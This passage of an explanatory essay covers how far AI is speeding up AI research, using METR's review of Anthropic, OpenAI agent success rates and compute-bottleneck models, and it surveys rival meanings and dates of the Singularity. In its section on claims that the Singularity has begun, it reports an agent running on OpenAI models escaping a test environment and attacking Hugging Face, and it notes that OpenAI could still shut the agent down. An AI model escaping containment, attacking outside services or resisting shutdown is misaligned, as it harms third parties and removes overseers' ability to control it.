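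Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

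OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to the November instalment of the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

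For a rough estimate of how such rates could affect a researcher's output, suppose every task takes equally long, delegation takes no time, and people do whatever the agents fail to finish. Researchers would then complete 1.3 times as many tasks at March's success rate and 1.85 times as many at October's. Checking the agents' work would reduce the gain, but agents would increase it by helping with tasks they don't finish and running experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. In September, OpenAI warned in an earlier instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress would probably lag behind measures like these. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

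### Experiments and computing power

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more in three steps:

- Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If only software progress has accelerated, it must be two to three times as fast as before.
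- Software progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown four- to ninefold.
- Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. To keep up the new pace, labour has to go on growing, and Cotra puts the increase needed by now at about tenfold.

She stresses that this is very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. A tenfold speed-up is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate.

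A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work people still do took up at most a tenth of their time before. That is hard to reconcile with agents failing more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, unless they are far more useful as assistants than you would expect from their success rate when working alone, or Anthropic is well ahead.

Greater computing power for experiments may explain part of the difference. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power available for research. To make progress 2.5 times as fast through labour alone, a company would need 5.3 times as much labour. If it also had 2.5 times as much computing power for experiments, it would need only 2.5 times as much labour. Tadepalli argues that a company would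 have a strong incentive to buy more computing power for its researchers once they became more productive. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but training compute may not include the computing power used for experiments. However, a record of what Anthropic bought would be stronger evidence than an incentive to buy.

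The dispute matters for whether the loop could run on a fixed number of chips. If better AI increased labour but not the supply of experiments, labour's exponent of 0.55 would weaken the loop, and progress would accelerate only if r exceeded about 1.8. Epoch's median estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, though the top of its range is well above 1.8.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as the supply of AI labour grew, the threshold would return to 1. This reply is good for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but weaker for ideas that show their value only in a full-sized training run, because a fixed number of chips can complete only a limited number of those runs.

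Training runs also often take months. Developers could use efficiency gains to shorten the runs rather than to make the models more capable, and Eth and Davidson think this could let progress keep accelerating. Ord accepts that the rounds of improvement could get shorter, but expects them to reach a minimum length.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings rule out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, since extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace without computing power limiting it. If Tadepalli is right that experiments increased as well, the findings rule out less. Davidson also allows that a shortage of computing power could matter later, and that some better algorithms may work only at scales that a fixed number of chips can't reach. METR's results made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but only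 moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take the finding on trust.

### From a doubled pace to a hard takeoff

Progress at twice the old pace is not close to a hard takeoff by itself. Suppose that research is running at twice the old pace when AI reaches human level, and that getting from there to AI far beyond human ability would take ten years at the old pace. At a constant doubled pace, the takeoff lasts five years. If the pace keeps doubling every year, the takeoff lasts two and a half years, and if it doubles every three months, about 13 months. To finish within six months, research would have to average at least 20 times the old pace.

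The speed-up's growth rate therefore matters more than its present size, and the speed-up has grown faster than well-informed people expected. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its early dates. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

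Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress, compared with the best pace sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra quotes a securities filing from early November in which Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

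The pace could also jump when AI takes over the last tasks people do, because no work would then have to wait for a human. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months now and might double every month or two after full automation. That would make software progress three to six times as fast before any further acceleration.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. So a takeoff lasting less than a year is more likely than not if getting from human-level to far superhuman AI requires three years of such progress, but has only about a 20% chance if it requires ten.

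## When the Singularity happened, or will

Several people who run AI companies say the intelligence explosion, which they call the Singularity, has already begun. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the Singularity around 2045, while the statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks it was over by the end of 1918. Their dates differ by more than a century mainly because they use the word for different events.

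### Four meanings of one word

In the 1950s Stanislaw Ulam recalled the mathematician John von Neumann speaking of an approaching "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes this but uses the term more narrowly, for the point at which our models of the world stop working because minds more intelligent than ours drive events. Those minds could be AI systems, computer networks together with their users, people closely linked to computers, or people with biologically improved brains. Without superhuman intelligence, he expects only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb.

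Yudkowsky (2007) calls Vinge's view the "event horizon" and distinguishes it from two others. In Kurzweil's view, "accelerating change", advances in technology speed up further advances and follow smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. The "intelligence explosion" is I. J. Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Good described it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), six years before his better-known paper.

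The milder versions of these views support one another, but Yudkowsky points out that the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who predicts the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI is assuming that we can predict a world run by minds smarter than ours, and that those minds won't make chips improve any faster.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) finds that every careful account of a Singularity by the middle of this century includes acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) looks for a transformation of human life, without requiring superintelligence, and finds it in the Industrial Revolution.

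| Meaning | Event that would date it | Proposed date |
|---|---|---|
| Limit to prediction | Minds more intelligent than any human begin to drive progress | 2005–2030 |
| Accelerating change | Technology reaches a chosen level on a projected curve | 2045 |
| Machines improving machines | A machine designs a better machine, which does the same | Probably before 2001 |
| Transformation of human life | Industry finishes remaking society | By the end of 1918 |

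Only the date before 2001 is clearly wrong. It comes from a 1965 paper in which Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

### Was it the Industrial Revolution?

Shalizi calls his idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but the nineteenth century meets most of his six criteria.

He begins with technology that grows exponentially but that even geniuses can't forecast far ahead. Thomas Malthus, for example, published his theory of subsistence incomes in 1798, shortly before it stopped being true in Britain.

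The next criterion is a disorienting change in how people live, think and organise themselves. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees that this happened. He writes that before 1800, an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning. Since then, at least in rich countries, machines have taken over most of the farming, spinning, digging and carrying that once occupied nearly everyone.

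Shalizi also requires the end of age-old limits of space and time. The transatlantic telegraph comes close to meeting this requirement, because before 1858 no message could cross the ocean faster than a ship.

His fourth criterion, that people embrace a fusion of humanity and machines, is harder to assess because he gives no example. Factory workers had to keep pace with machines, but only at work. Nothing in 1918 resembled the link Vinge has in mind, which would be so close that we could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.

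The last two criteria are the creation of vast, inhuman systems for processing information and a drive in those systems to expand. Shalizi identifies the systems as markets and bureaucracies, which did spread over much of the world. But he grants that they are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", so the nineteenth century does not meet Vinge's definition of the Singularity.

A market coordinates more work than any person could plan, so one could call it intelligent, much as Evans and colleagues treat institutions as a form of intelligence. But it was people, with the same brains as their grandparents, who designed better markets and steam engines. The nineteenth century therefore fits the Singularity very well as a transformation of human life and fairly well as a limit to prediction, but not as machines improving machines.

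The end date is the weakest part of the case. Shalizi doesn't explain why the Singularity ended by 1918, and growth in world population and output continued to accelerate until the middle of the twentieth century. DeLong calls 1776 to 1914 the real singularity, but he also describes a longer transformation. He says the British Industrial Revolution opened up the possibilities between 1750 and 1870, and the period from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to follow. In 2013 only a tenth of humanity lived in countries with an average income above $20,000, so he expected the transformation to continue through much of the next two centuries.

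In *The Singularity Is Over*, Mason agrees with Shalizi and adds that "by any reasonable metric" innovation has been slower in the past half-century than in any other since the late 1700s. Economic growth is some evidence for his claim, but the falling cost of computing, also a reasonable metric, is evidence against it.

Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that history contains no true singularity. He argues that societies eventually absorbed writing, printing, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet into new institutions. Whether an event meets this standard depends on which societies are counted. The Columbian Exchange, which followed Europe's contact with the Americas in 1492, destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires, though European states survived it.

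If Shalizi is right, the only Singularity on record was a very soft takeoff, lasting more than a century. Another could still be fast, because the nineteenth century lacked the feedback loop that makes people expect a hard takeoff.

### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's 2045

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He gave specific years because a critic had complained that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years.

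Estimates of the hardware needed to match a human brain varied enormously. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every 1.1 years, these gaps would close in 11 and 37 years, in 2003 and 2029. If it doubled every two years, they would close in 2012 and 2058. Vinge doesn't give this calculation, but it shows how much his window depends on the pace of hardware.

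He also described what might happen if the Singularity never came. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate complex hardware design, and nothing would ever "wake up". Progress in ordinary processors did slow around then, but mainly because of heat, and AI developers could turn to graphics chips.

The period in which Vinge expected the Singularity ends in four years. So far, the condition he set holds only in a few fields, such as mathematics, and people still direct AI research.

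Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* forecast that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A LessWrong wiki article explains that such dates come from projecting trends in chips, internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scanners. The sixteen years between the two dates make Kurzweil's forecast a soft takeoff, though people often associate him with a sudden break.

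The forecast for 2029 looks much less eccentric than it once did. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, says artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive within four years. Kurzweil was right to expect much more computing power, but much of the recent growth has come from companies buying more chips, which his curves for the price of computing don't measure.

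The 2045 date is harder to defend. If AI takes over AI research by 2029 and the feedback loop is strong, sixteen years is far too long. If the loop is weak, the hardware trend doesn't show when people and machines would merge. Forecasts also differ on how far the trend can go. *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor* (2014) contrasts Kurzweil's projection, which passes 10⁵⁰, with an S-shaped curve from the physicist Theodore Modis that levels off at 10²⁵.

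### Counting milestones since the Big Bang

Kurzweil also used a list of history's most important events, which Modis had compiled from thirteen sources. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reprints the 28 milestones. They run from the Big Bang through the first mammals, stone tools, farming and the steam engine to the internet, and the gaps between them shrink from billions of years to decades. The Russian researcher Alexander Panov made a similar list of 20 turning points since the origin of life.

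Researchers such as Andrey Korotayev then fitted hyperbolas to these lists. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the formula for the list that Modis and Kurzweil used:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here t is the year. The formula gives about one milestone every 49 years in 1929, one every five years in 2019 and two a year in 2028. The rate becomes infinite in 2029, or in 2027 for Panov's list.

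Bellina and colleagues criticise Korotayev for treating the milestone curve and the population curve that ended on 13 November 2026 as products of the same process. The number of people goes to infinity in the population formula, while in the milestone formula it is the rate of milestones that does so, and their total rises slowly until almost the end. The milestone formula gives 4.7 milestones between 1929 and 2019 and another 4.7 between 2019 and 2028.

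The forecasts for the next few milestones differ greatly. The exponential and S-curve dates come from Modis, and the hyperbola's dates follow from the formula if we start with the internet in 1995.

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential | Hyperbola ending in 2029 | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2009 | 2008 | 2033 |
| 2nd | 2015 | 2016 | 2078 |
| 3rd | 2018 | 2021 | 2146 |
| 4th | 2020 | 2024 | 2270 |
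| 5th | 2021 | 2026 | 2515 |

Modis sees no event since the 1990s that compares with the internet, nuclear energy or the discovery of DNA's structure. He concludes that change is now at its fastest and will soon slow down. Yudkowsky mentions an old definition of the Singularity as the moment of fastest change. By that definition, Modis dates the Singularity to about the present.

His evidence for a slowdown is weak, though. The exponential and the S-curve fit his data about equally well except at the most recent point, and he chooses the milestones himself. Language models could well be the next milestone, which would come later than the exponential predicts but earlier than the S-curve does.

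The acceleration may come partly from how people choose the events. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, noticed in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) that history seems to converge on about 2040. Modern humans spread from Africa 2⁹ lifetimes before that date, and writing appeared 2⁶ lifetimes before it. But he suggested that people and history books may give equal space to longer and longer periods further back in time.

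Selecting more events from the recent past than from the distant past would create the appearance of a Singularity where there was none. Suppose that one equally important event happened every century for 10,000 years. A historian listing seven of them might choose those from 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400 years ago. Each gap between events would be half as long as the one before, and the gaps would appear to shrink to zero in her own lifetime. A historian writing a thousand years earlier could have made the same kind of list, in which the gaps appeared to shrink to zero in his lifetime.

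Some of the dates on the lists also look wrong. Bellina and colleagues list techniques for starting fire at 19,200 years ago, but Colagè and d'Errico put fire-making at about 400,000 years ago. Modis gives his dates in years before 2000, while Bellina and colleagues print nearly the same numbers as years before 2020. This moves the internet from 1995 to 2015. Shifting every event by 20 years moves the fitted Singularity by 20 years.

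Fitted dates are unstable even when the data are sound, because they depend on the last observation. Bellina and colleagues give the example that Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800, would have predicted a singularity about 300 years ahead, while Napoleon would have predicted one about 30 years ahead. They also show that if new things arise from combinations of existing ones, growth becomes infinite in a finite time only when the model treats time as continuous. If time advances in separate steps, as in Ord's rounds of research, growth is extremely fast but always finite.

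Economic output gives independent evidence that history accelerated, because measuring it doesn't require anyone to decide which events were important. The milestone lists add very little to that evidence, and the closeness of the two dates, 2027 and 2029, is not a reason to expect anything in either year.

### Claims that it has begun

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that the takeoff had started. He said that we are "past the event horizon" but that the singularity "happens bit by bit". AI was already helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. He expected the curve of progress to look vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back, as it always had.

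That last remark undermines the claim about an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. If ability doubles every year, each year adds as much as all previous years together. This is true at every point on the curve, so we can't tell from the curve alone when we crossed such a boundary.

Altman was more definite in July 2026, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk had been saying so since January. LaPresse (2026) reports that he defined it as a point of no return, at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Ma (2026) reports that in February he saw a website where AI agents post messages to one another as its beginning. Electrek (2026) points out that he had earlier predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

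Hassabis was more cautious. He ended Google's developer conference in May by saying that we are in the "foothills of the singularity". In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, Albergotti (2026) quotes him using the word for "the era that we're in". With a definition that loose, the claim is hard to dispute but not very informative. His forecast in Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) is more specific. He says AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and happen ten times faster. By DeLong's dates for the Industrial Revolution, 1776 to 1914, that would take about 14 years, which is a soft takeoff.

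Critics mostly reply with stricter definitions. Altman and Musk spoke in July, just after an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, a research director whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, replied that the agent was still pursuing a task people had set, could not sustain itself and did not stop OpenAI from shutting it down. This answers Musk well, because a system that its owners can switch off is not obviously past a point of no return.

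The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) objects that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. The objection about self-improvement has weakened since July, because METR now attributes most of Anthropic's faster progress to help from AI. But Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. By Good's definition, the process has started but has not yet become an intelligence explosion.

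Others accept the predicted direction of AI but question how fast it will progress or whether it will turn out well. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects mainly to Altman's assurance that everything will be fine. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thinks the best sceptical arguments concern speed and scale. Those arguments suggest that self-improvement will be slower and superintelligence more uneven than enthusiasts expect, but not that AI is heading in a different direction.

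### Could people inside a Singularity recognise it?

Hassabis thinks we will recognise the foothills of the Singularity only in about ten years. The Industrial Revolution suggests it could take longer, since its name became common in English only in the 1880s, about a century after the revolution began. If Hanson's model of growth is right, people working in the new sector may notice the change long before anyone else. Vinge thought even the researchers might be surprised, because they would believe they were only adjusting a few parameters.

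What we should measure depends on how we define the Singularity. If it means machines improving machines, developers could test for it by letting an AI system build its successor without human guidance, letting the successor do the same, and checking whether each round brought at least as much improvement per month as the last. Faster progress with people still involved isn't enough evidence, because the gains might stop without them.

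If we are approaching a limit to prediction, forecasts made a fixed time ahead should keep getting worse, until even those for the next year are little better than guesses. The evidence so far is mixed. Williams recalls that in 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. So some experts could still forecast AI several years ahead, although many didn't.

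Makrehchi proposes five signs that AI has left the pattern of earlier technologies:

- Simple scaling trends stop predicting performance in many fields.
- Systems improve their own training or use without human oversight.
- Harm grows faster than audits and other safeguards can contain it.
- Computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress.
- Change overwhelms schools, law and the labour market within months, when they need years to adapt.

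Most of these signs have no numerical threshold, so two people could look at the same evidence and choose different years. The signs could also appear in different years.

A transformation of human life is the sign of the Singularity that is easiest to confirm, but it is also the slowest to appear. World output would be a reasonable measure of such a change, and it was still growing at about its usual rate when Altman said the Singularity had arrived.
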